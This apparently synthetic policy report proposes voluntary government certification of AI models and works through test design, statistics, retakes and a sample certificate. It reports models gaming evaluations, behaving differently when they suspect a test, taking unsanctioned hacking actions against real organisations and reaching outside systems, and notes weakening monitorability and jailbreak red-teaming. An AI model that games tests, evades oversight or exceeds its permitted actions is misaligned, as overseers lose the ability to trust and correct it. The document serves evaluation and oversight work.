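# Government safety certification of AI models as a voluntary service, and what happens when developers decline

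## What government AI evaluators do now and what certification would add

Several governments test advanced AI models through bodies that this report calls state evaluators. Their staff look for abilities that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to prevent this. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Both concentrate on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, and mostly test with the developer's consent.

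This arrangement gives the developer a list of problems to fix and the government an early look at upcoming models, but it gives the developer nothing to show customers. With a certification service, a developer would apply to the government evaluator, pay for the tests and, if its model met a published standard, receive a certificate it could use in marketing, bids for public contracts or talks with insurers. The service would be voluntary, as testing is now.

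### Britain's institute and America's centre

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The idea came from a meeting that year between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. By May 2026 it had about 100 staff, many from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government merged with the business department in July 2026, as Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026).

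The £360 million of government backing reported by The Star is a total, not a yearly budget. The June 2025 Spending Review included £240 million for AISI, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes as part of a £2 billion settlement for AI. Highways Magazine reported that the settlement runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30, so the £240 million, split evenly, would come to £60 million a year, or roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

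The American body is much smaller and has been renamed twice. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as TechSpot reported in *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

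The US centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. One director lasted only days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the centre will soften its findings as a result, to spare the industry, while others think the attention could bring it more money. The critics' worry is more serious for a body that might one day issue certificates.

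### How the evaluators get access, and what they test

Both bodies work by agreement. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. It has still gained access through developers' goodwill. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. In September the White House asked the leading developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI lost access because of the request and got it back after 17 days, though no developer is reported to have changed its mind about testing during that time.

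NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records the first two American agreements, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Each company promised access to its major new models before and after public release. Access before release, called pre-deployment access, is the valuable part because the developer can still fix what the testers find. In May 2026 the institute, since renamed CAISI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the earlier agreements to follow the Trump administration's instructions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The newer agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Developers frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed so that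 testers can see what the model can do without them.

The American remit is narrower. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, along with the abilities of foreign rivals' systems and any backdoors in them. AISI covers the same weapons and hacking risks, but also studies effects on people and society, such as whether a model can manipulate what someone believes. It also tests models' safeguards and how far a model can carry out long tasks on its own in ways that might limit human oversight.

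The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes four testing methods. The cheapest is an automated set of questions and tasks, with a language model marking the answers against a rubric written by human experts. For agent evaluations, staff give a model software tools and a task with many steps, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it has to find a hidden item in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. In human uplift studies, the slowest method, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search.

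The Star described how a red team sent thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make anthrax, until it produced a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so none of them would currently meet a certification standard that required unbreakable safeguards.

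Because there is little time to test a model before its release, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has piloted three levels of testing. The lightest uses only automated tests and takes one to two weeks from start to report. If those tests turn up something surprising, staff spend another week or two testing the model by hand. For a big jump in ability, they do full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks. AISI called these levels a work in progress and warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

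### Evaluation, audit, certificate, accreditation, licence

People use these five words loosely, and much of the argument about certifying AI depends on which one they mean. Suppose an imaginary company, Calder, is about to release a model called Tarn 2.

AISI and CAISI already evaluate AI models. Their staff ask Tarn 2 about growing viruses, set it to work on a practice network, and time how long an expert needs to get past its safeguards. The results show how many questions Tarn 2 answered as well as a specialist and how many hours its safeguards held. Tarn 2 doesn't pass or fail, because nobody has set a pass mark.

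An audit checks whether Calder follows its own rules. Suppose the company has promised to test every model for hacking ability before release and to log everyone who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone would need to run a copy). An auditor reads the test records and the logs, interviews some staff, and may never interact with Tarn 2. If Calder's rules are weak, it can pass the audit with a dangerous model. The voluntary pact that Trump announced in September 2026 mostly concerns audits of this kind. It asks companies to have outside auditors confirm that their controls and monitoring work, though TechSpot noted that the companies can apparently pick their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

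A certificate ties a test to a standard. A recognised body writes down in advance what a model must do, or must fail to do. It then tests Tarn 2 and announces that this version met the standard on that date. Calder may now display the scheme's mark, which is a logo or an agreed form of words. If Calder retrains the model in June, the certificate does not cover the new version, though visitors to the company's website might assume from the logo that it does.

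Accreditation establishes that a tester is competent. If a private laboratory tests Tarn 2 in place of AISI, somebody has to accredit the laboratory, and in Britain the natural candidate is the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS). An accredited laboratory can still conclude that Tarn 2 fails, and the laboratory's accreditation is no evidence about a model it has not examined.

A licence is permission that Calder would need before it could lawfully release Tarn 2. Without a licensing law, Calder can release the model even if the model fails the certificate's test or Calder never applies for certification. Britain has no legal framework for frontier AI safety, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) shows. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026),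 provides for voluntary testing and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

### Why AISI has not certified models

AISI has disavowed certification since its founding. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) told Parliament that the institute's evaluations would not aim to "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'". The institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions, so those stayed with developers. DSIT also conceded that evaluations might not reveal the limits of a model's abilities or show that its safeguards work.

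*Early lessons*, which the institute wrote before its name changed in 2025, says the science is "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification.

The 2023 statement is a decision about the institute's job, which ministers could reverse at any time. The later objection is a judgement about the state of the science, which ministers cannot reverse but better tests could make out of date. In that judgement, the AI Security Institute (AISI) took certification to mean "confident assurances that a particular system is 'safe'". A certificate for Tarn 2 in the sense above would claim only that one version met one standard on one date, and AISI did not rule that out.

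Its reasons still apply to the smaller claim, though. The staff wrote that they had a long way to go before they could claim to get nearly as much out of a model as a determined user could. They also worried that someone might in future manipulate a system to fail particular tests so that it looked less capable than it was. If the standard is that testers could not get a certain kind of help out of Tarn 2, the model could meet it because it is harmless or because its testers failed to get help that others could have got.

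Neither AISI nor CAISSI sells a certificate for a model today, and their descriptions of themselves show no change in position. AISI added a note about its new name to *Early lessons* but left the sentence on certification as it was. NIST lists CAISSI's work as making voluntary agreements, running evaluations, writing guidelines and helping industry develop voluntary standards, and does not include certification. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST unveiled a platform in July 2026 that will grade models' performance in select areas. Such a grade would show how well a model performed but would not set a passing standard. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten critical gaps in Britain's arrangements, which suggests that AISI had not started issuing certificates.

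### The proposal

Suppose one of them did. Calder would apply, naming the exact version of Tarn 2 and the standard it hoped to meet, and pay a fee. The state evaluator's staff would run the tests and, if Tarn 2 met the standard, issue a certificate. Calder could then show the certificate to a hospital choosing between models, attach it to a bid for a government contract, or send it to an insurer working out a premium.

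Only the testing exists now, and it would have to change. AISI saves its most thorough work for models that look worrying, but applicants for the same certificate would expect the same tests. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards stripped down, which are right for finding out what a model can do. But customers buy the version with the safeguards on, so a certificate about safeguards would have to be based on tests of that version.

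Certification would add a fee, a pass mark and a public verdict. AISI now keeps much of its research private and shares it with certain government agencies and companies, whose specialists can read a finding along with its caveats. Certification would also reach non-specialists, such as a hospital's purchasing manager, who would see a logo without the caveats.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri have proposed something close to this. They want AISI to help set requirements for British firms that test AI systems, especially for use in critical national infrastructure such as power and water, and they want UKAS to certify the firms that qualify. The government would gain a list of dependable suppliers, and the firms would gain a mark of quality that would help them win private customers too. Much of this commercial reasoning also applies to certifying models. But their plan certifies the tester, which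 this report calls accreditation, so a buyer would learn nothing from the certificate about Tarn 2. They accept that even this plan would take AISI beyond its remit as a security research body and would need a deliberate political decision. Certifying models itself would take AISI further beyond that remit.

Whether a government should offer certification depends on whether the certificate would be meaningful, given what tests can and cannot establish about a model, and whether the developers whose models most need testing would apply. Those developers have the most reason to decline, which a voluntary scheme allows, while a careful developer with a well-behaved model has little to fear from the test. The two questions are linked because a stricter standard would make the certificate more valuable to those who earned it but would also give developers unsure of passing another reason not to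 apply.

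## What a certificate could truthfully say about a model

Suppose Calder applies and Tarn 2 does well on the tests. The evaluator still has to decide what to write on the certificate. It could write that Tarn 2 "was tested", that it "scored X on test Y", that it "stayed below danger threshold Z", or that it "is safe". Each claim requires more evidence than the one before, and a busy customer may read any of the first three as "is safe".

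### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

To say truthfully that a model "was tested", a certifier needs only a record of which version the evaluator had, for how long, and what its staff did with it. METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, publishes records of this kind. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, could read the model's visible reasoning, and gave the model a small number of named tasks. But METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. The word "tested" would cover both this arrangement and a month of hands-on attacks by specialists.

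A buyer will probably take "tested" to mean "passed". Anthropic could truthfully have advertised that Apollo Research, another outside tester, had tested Claude Opus 4.6, but a buyer would have been wrong to infer that the model had passed. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of the testing. Apollo examined two early versions of the model for misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims that its developer did not intend. Preliminary tests found nothing egregious, but the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

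To certify that a model "scored X on test Y", the evaluator has to record the exact test, the settings, the number of tries and the marking method. The score also needs a comparison, since 62% means little to a hospital that doesn't know how specialists or other models did. The usual mistake is to treat the score as a general trait of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that performance can vary greatly between kinds of hacking, so a low score on one kind is weak evidence about the others. A high score can mislead too, because a model can appear to finish a hard task when it has exploited a flaw in the task or its surroundings. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

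The evaluator has to define Z before writing "stayed below danger threshold Z". AISI's staff start by mapping how an ability could lead to real harm, then look for the point at which a model would remove a barrier that now stops attackers. They hope eventually to decide in advance which test results count as crossing that point. Because the claim is about what Tarn 2 cannot do, they would also need grounds for thinking they had seen nearly all of its abilities.

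Anthropic already makes claims of this sort about its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model below the CB-2 threshold, at which a model could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic held that judgement "with some uncertainty". It also judged that the model had reached the lower threshold, CB-1, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A certificate reading "Below CB-2" would be accurate, but a purchasing manager could easily take it to mean that the model can't help with weapons at all.

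Nobody has enough evidence to certify that a model "is safe". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives some idea of how much evidence that would take. The company's argument about one danger, misalignment in high-stakes settings, depends on eight main claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that the company has thought adequately about how things could go wrong. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It concludes that the risk is low. It previously rated the risk as very low, but raised its rating after its models' conduct in cybersecurity tests came to light.

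A hospital that reads "safe" on a certificate will assume that the model is safe to use in its own wards. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, point out that outcomes depend on who uses a system, for what purpose and under what oversight, and that a test of the model measures none of these. A certificate that calls a model "safe" therefore misleads even a buyer who reads it correctly.

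### What testers can miss

Elicitation is the testers' term for drawing out a model's full ability. They try different prompts, train the model further on the kind of task being tested, or build software that gives it tools and queries it repeatedly. A high score shows that the model has the ability, if it didn't cheat, but a low score shows only that one team got no further with the time and methods it had. After a model's release, a determined group can spend months on it, compared with METR's ten business days, and may have software that did not exist when the testers finished.

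Safeguards have a similar problem, and the evidence about them becomes outdated faster. AISI's red team used to need minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. For the next generation of models it needed several hours, roughly a 40-fold improvement according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model's safeguards have yet held out, so an evaluator can certify how many hours of expert effort Tarn 2's safeguards withstood, but not that they are unbreakable. Once someone posts a working method online, the next attacker may need only minutes.

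Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. It matters most for claims about conduct. If Tarn 2 behaves well only when it suspects a test, the evaluator has certified only its behaviour in tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports new findings from the institute's pre-release testing. In one of those tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. That figure doesn't show how often the model decided that it was in a test, or acted differently as a result.

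Anthropic has tried to count the cases where a model's awareness of being tested affected what it did. In its automated audits, investigators with tools for reading a model's internal activity linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

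A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but larger studies had consistent results. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises experiments by Apollo Research with OpenAI, and by Anthropic, in which models misbehaved more when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested.

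An evaluator can't correct for this effect by marking every result down, because it doesn't always run in that direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, with a true description and a false one moving the results substantially in opposite directions. A study of robot control, *SayDo* (2026), found that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was unsafe in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Yet in one episode, a model reasoned that the right answer in a simulated test might be to refuse, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid anyway,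 and did so.

AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of suspicion. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may act recklessly because it believes nothing is at stake, and the test then overstates the danger. A model may also behave well because it realises the testers are checking its alignment, in which case the test understates the danger. I don't expect any single correction to work for both.

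 The evaluator can at least print how often the model suspected a test, and repeat some runs with the clues removed.

A certificate for one version of a model may not be accurate for the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 5. In longer conversations, the new version handled questions about biological weapons better, but it did worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. A certificate for Opus 5 would have understated its successor's performance in one area and overstated it in two others. Even testing before release doesn't guarantee that the evaluator has the version customers will get. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) examined a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early", and it published its observations almost seven weeks after making them.

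A developer can also change what a model can do without retraining it, for example by adding web search or letting it take in longer documents. AISI counts both as reasons to test again. It also advises retesting when outsiders discover a new way around safeguards or build better software for running agents, which Calder could not control. So a certificate needs an expiry date even if Calder makes no further changes to Tarn 2.

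### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose an evaluator picks 300 requests at random from those that Tarn 2 will face, and it handles every one properly. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The evaluator can therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out lower ones. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit when there are no failures. At a 1% failure rate, 10 million uses of Tarn 2 would mean 100,000 failures.

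The 300 trials are also consistent with a true rate of zero. But the evaluator would need about three million clean trials to bring the upper limit down to one in a million.

Real tests often have far fewer than 300 runs. When AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards, it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a team that stopped after five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

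A test of this size is unlikely to catch rarer failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking test. It found three cases of the model getting into outside systems, or about one in 47,000. A test of 300 runs would miss a failure that rare more than 99% of the time. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of all kinds, bringing the total to four incidents, or about one in 120 million. The rates differ mostly because of what the company counted, since in most of the 481 million transcripts the model had little chance to do anything of the kind. A failure rate on a certificate can't be interpreted unless the evaluator says which uses it covers.

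The calculation also requires the 300 trials to be a random sample of real use, and they never quite are. Testers write the requests themselves, and attackers reuse whatever works instead of choosing requests at random. The trials should also be independent. If the evaluator reworded ten requests thirty times each, it may have learned little more than it would have from ten trials. A person, or more likely another language model, has to detect every failure. Tarn 2 also has to behave the same way in use as it did in the test, and evaluation awareness or updates could make its behavior differ.

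Not all of these errors make the model look safer than it is. Specialists looking for weaknesses test Tarn 2 harder than ordinary customers do, so 300 failed attacks by skilled attackers would be better evidence of safety than 300 random requests. But those attacks wouldn't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

### Why failed attempts must count

Suppose 1,000 models apply for certification, of which 200 are unsafe by the standard's own definition and 800 are safe. A decent test might fail 80% of the unsafe models and pass 90% of the safe ones. It would then certify 40 unsafe models and 720 safe ones, so 5.3% of certified models would be unsafe, compared with 20% of applicants.

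Suppose the rules allow up to three attempts, and each result is independent of the last. Of the 160 unsafe models that failed, 32 pass the second time and about 26 the third, so about 98 unsafe models now have certificates. Nearly all of the 800 safe models have them too. The unsafe share of certified models is 10.9%, about double what it was, although the test and the models are the same. With unlimited attempts, every model would eventually pass and the share would rise back to 20%, so a buyer would learn nothing from the certificate.

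Retakes are useful because the test wrongly failed 80 safe models the first time. One way to help those models is to let a model that failed earn a certificate by passing two fresh tests in a row. About 785 safe models and about 46 unsafe ones then end up with certificates, so only 5.6% of certified models are unsafe. Most of the wrongly failed models get their certificates, and an unsafe model is much less likely to pass by chance. The evaluator should also print earlier failures on the certificate, including those of versions that Calder has since renamed.

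Real retakes wouldn't be independent. If Calder resubmits an unchanged Tarn 2 and the evaluator runs the same test, the model will probably fail for the same reasons, so retakes would do less harm than in the example. The greater worry is that Calder could learn what the test contains and train Tarn 2 to pass it without fixing the underlying problem. Using new questions for each attempt would make that harder.

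The 5.3% also depends on the share of applicants that are unsafe. If half were unsafe, the same test with no retakes would leave 18% of certified models unsafe. Calculating any of these figures requires an estimate of how often the test is wrong, which nobody can make without another way to identify unsafe models. For rare and serious dangers, there may be no such way until after the harm occurs.

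### Starting before the standards are settled

There is no accepted standard for what a frontier model must do to pass, and AISI itself thought the science too young, which could be a reason for certification to wait. Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that certification may need ways of measuring that organisations don't yet have. They reply that frontier developers already produce a lot of the evidence, including tests before release, red-team results, monitoring logs and incident records, though someone still has to put it into a common form and check it independently. They propose tiers, with the lowest based on evidence that many responsible organisations already have and the higher ones requiring more. They would revise the thresholds regularly as measurement improves.

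This is a good answer to the complaint that there is nothing to certify, but a weaker one to the complaint that the evidence may be wrong. Putting test results into a common form doesn't make them valid, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves warn that benchmark tests may mislead about the direction of a risk as well as its size. If two developers' models behave well because they have detected the test, the results will be comparable but will mislead both developers.

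Their reply works best for narrow claims. An evaluator can already record how many hours specialists needed to get round Tarn 2's safeguards and compare that number with results for other models tested in the same way. Threshold claims need much more confidence in elicitation, so certificates should add them later, one danger at a time, and should never state that a model "is safe".

When a standard is revised, the same words can come to mean different things. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report records updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing in September as it did in July. The certificate should therefore name the edition of the standard, and the evaluator should keep old editions where buyers can find them.

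Monitoring after release could make up for some of what the tests miss, but the evaluator can't rely on it too heavily. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind AISI's December findings, reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

### A certificate for Tarn 2

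METR's summaries are a useful template for a certificate's wording. In them, METR identifies the model snapshot, dates its observations, describes the access it had and acknowledges uncertainty. It also discloses that its agreement with Anthropic was unpaid, that METR wrote the first draft, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. A state evaluator that charges a fee would have at least as much reason to disclose its relationship with the developer.

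The certificate below, its standard and all its figures are imaginary. It covers only how well Tarn 2's safeguards prevent the model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

> **Certificate of testing: Tarn 2, version 2.0.3**
>
> Standard: Safeguards Against Biological Misuse, first edition.
>
> Version: 2.0.3, with the safeguards Calder supplies to all customers. The public register holds a digital fingerprint of this version.
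>
> Dates of testing: 1 to 26 March 2027.
>
> Tests and results: We made 300 requests for dangerous help, drawn at random from the standard's private collection. Tarn 2 gave no help that met the standard's definition of dangerous. This result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1% on requests like these. Our specialists then tried to get round the safeguards and found a general method after 31 hours. The standard requires at least 20 hours.
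>
> Signs of test awareness: In 114 of the 300 trials (38%), Tarn 2 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. We do not know how this affected the results.
>
> Earlier attempts: Version 2.0.1 failed on 12 January 2027. Version 2.0.3 therefore had to pass two fresh sets of tests, and the results above combine both.
>
> Access: Calder gave us 20 working days with the model, its visible reasoning, and a copy without safeguards. We did not have the model's weights or training data.
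>
> Independence: Calder paid our standard fee. It read a draft to correct errors and protect confidential information. We decided the final wording.
>
> Exclusions: We did not test for help with hacking or chemical weapons, or for misalignment. This certificate does not cover retrained copies, or Tarn 2 when connected to outside tools. It is not a finding that Tarn 2 is safe, for any use.
>
> Expiry: 30 September 2027, or the day Calder changes the model or its safeguards, whichever is sooner.

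## How the service would run, from application to withdrawal, and who pays

Before a state evaluator could certify Tarn 2, it would have to agree terms with Calder, get access to the model without letting anyone steal it, and decide how to handle its testers' findings. Most of these steps have precedents in AISI's own practice, in outside evaluators' contracts with Anthropic, and in a long-running American and Canadian scheme for certifying encryption products.

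### Application and contract

Calder's application would name version 2.0.3, describe its safeguards and list any earlier attempts. The evaluator could fix the list of dangers to test for or let Calder choose them. A fixed list for each certificate seems better, because Calder would otherwise leave out whatever Tarn 2 was bad at, and a hospital reading the certificate might not notice. Letting Calder choose would be cheaper, though, and might attract more applicants. With fixed lists, Calder could still apply for the biological certificate without the hacking one, but it couldn't skip any of the tests required for either.

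The evaluator would also have to decide whether to announce applications. NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows which companies have encryption products under review and the stage each product has reached. On 24 November 2026 it had 182 entries, eight of which NIST counted but did not display. A public list makes it hard for a company to withdraw quietly when the tests go badly. Calder's rivals would also learn from it that a new model was coming, so the evaluator might keep the application private and publish the entry on the day Tarn 2 goes on sale.

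The clause on publication would probably be the hardest to negotiate. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review but let it appear with minor changes. Under newer terms, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

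A certifier could not let Calder veto publication, because Calder would use the veto to block a failing result. Redaction is tolerable if the evaluator can tell readers about it, though readers must then trust much of the evaluator's account without seeing the evidence. A state evaluator could reduce that problem by showing the unredacted file to a second public body, such as a national audit office.

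### Secure access

Testers need more access to a model than customers get. The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for a version without safeguards alongside the one the company will release, the ability to train the model further, and regular talks with the company's own testers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, lists seven security risks of such access, including theft of the model, stolen passwords or keys, and access that continues after the test should have ended.

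Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes how easily a key can leak. A METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in an AI-written app switched off the login check for several days. Attackers took a key from the app and used $600,000 in credits that a developer had given METR. The key belonged to METR's account for public models. A stolen key to an unreleased Tarn 2 without its safeguards would be far more dangerous.

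The evaluator could run Tarn 2 on its own computers or test it remotely on Calder's. With its own copy, the evaluator could keep its questions secret, but the model could then be stolen from either place. Remote testing keeps the weights at Calder, but Calder's staff might be able to read the questions and train the next version on them. To guard against this, AISI seeks a guarantee that the company will not log the tests. Remote testing with that guarantee, and with access keys that expire when the testing period ends, is probably the better default. AISI also gives each company and each pre-release test a code name and restricts files to the staff who need them.

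### Testing and the timetable

Since every applicant would face the same tests, the evaluator could start the slow work on the first day without waiting for an automated test to flag a problem. AISI's three levels of testing might take two months if run one after another, but might fit into four weeks if run in parallel.

Before it receives a model, the AI Security Institute already writes down its methods, its marking rules and the form its main claims will take, and has senior staff and outside advisers check them. This mainly saves time during testing. A certifier would need to do the same, because it would also stop the certifier or the developer from changing the pass mark after seeing the results.

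The timetable below takes four weeks for testing from AISI's durations. The other figures are assumptions.

| Stage | No repairs | One round of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Application and contract | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Setting up access | 1 week | 1 week |
| Testing | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Draft findings and Calder's comments | 1 week | 1 week |
| Repairs | none | 2 weeks |
| Retest | none | 2 weeks |
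| Decision and publication | 1 week | 1 week |
| Total | 9 weeks | 13 weeks |

Thirteen weeks is long relative to the time between model releases. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026 and had followed it with versions 5.1 and 5.2 by the start of December. That is a new version at least every four months on average, in one of the company's several product lines. If Calder releases models at a similar pace and applies on release day, Tarn 2 could be close to replacement when its certificate arrives.

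Calder could save three weeks by signing a standing contract and keeping the access arrangements in place between models. The evaluator could also do the slow work on an early version and confirm the results on the final one. AISI has considered testing such "proxy" models, but how similar they must be to the released model is still unresolved. A developer that makes frequent small updates would also need a shorter procedure for those updates, or it would have to choose between keeping its certificate and fixing its model.

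### Draft findings, repairs and the decision

When the testing ends, Calder should see a draft so that it can correct errors in it and fix the problems the testers found. Complete transcripts would make repairs easiest, but they would also reveal the test questions. A one-page summary would protect the questions but might not tell Calder's engineers what to fix. The evaluator should explain any jailbreak in full, because attackers might find the same method, but keep its own collection of questions private.

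After Calder makes repairs, the evaluator could retest only the part that failed or repeat everything. Partial retests are faster, but a repair can make other parts worse, just as Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor in one area and worse in others. A reasonable compromise is to repeat all the automated tests, which are cheap, and have specialists retest only the safeguards Calder changed. Any retest should use new questions and count as another attempt.

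ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, requires a certifier to assign the final decision to people who took no part in the evaluation. The testers know the model best, but after weeks of working with Calder's engineers, they may want the repairs to succeed. For Tarn 2, the decision could go to a panel of three officials who have the test report and can ask for more runs.

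If Tarn 2 passes, the evaluator publishes the certificate and a short report, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Deciding what to publish is harder if the model fails. Publishing every failure would give buyers the most information but deter cautious developers from applying. Publishing none would let Calder sell a model that it knows has failed. The evaluator might keep a failure confidential while the model is unreleased and publish it if Calder releases that version anyway. That would let Calder fix the model in private.

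### Monitoring, withdrawal and appeal

The cheapest way to monitor Tarn 2 is to require Calder to report changes and incidents, but the evaluator would then depend on the company with the most to lose from reporting them. The evaluator could also open an ordinary customer account without identifying itself and rerun the automated tests every month. A few days' work would show whether customers are getting the certified version and whether a jailbreak posted online works on it.

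If one does, the evaluator could suspend the certificate immediately, post a notice on the public register, and give Calder a fixed period to respond. Immediate withdrawal would be less fair to Calder, while waiting for a reply before acting would leave the hospital relying on a certificate that the evaluator had reason to doubt. If Calder could not fix the fault, the evaluator would withdraw the certificate. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) sets out a similar process for flaws discovered in encryption products.

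Calder could appeal against a failure or a withdrawal. An internal panel would be quick and understand the tests, but it might be reluctant to overrule its colleagues. Outside experts would be more independent, though the few people who know this field often work for developers or evaluators. The appeal should probably go to outsiders with no current ties to Calder or its rivals. It should probably cover only errors of fact or procedure, because if the panel could decide afresh whether Tarn 2 was safe enough, every failed applicant would have a reason to appeal. The suspension should stay in force during the appeal.

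### What it would cost

Suppose ten staff spend four weeks testing Tarn 2 at £4,000 each per week, for a total of £160,000. Computing adds £100,000, and a 25% charge for overheads such as security and management brings the bill to £325,000. A two-week retest with the same staff and half the computing would add £162,500, including overheads.

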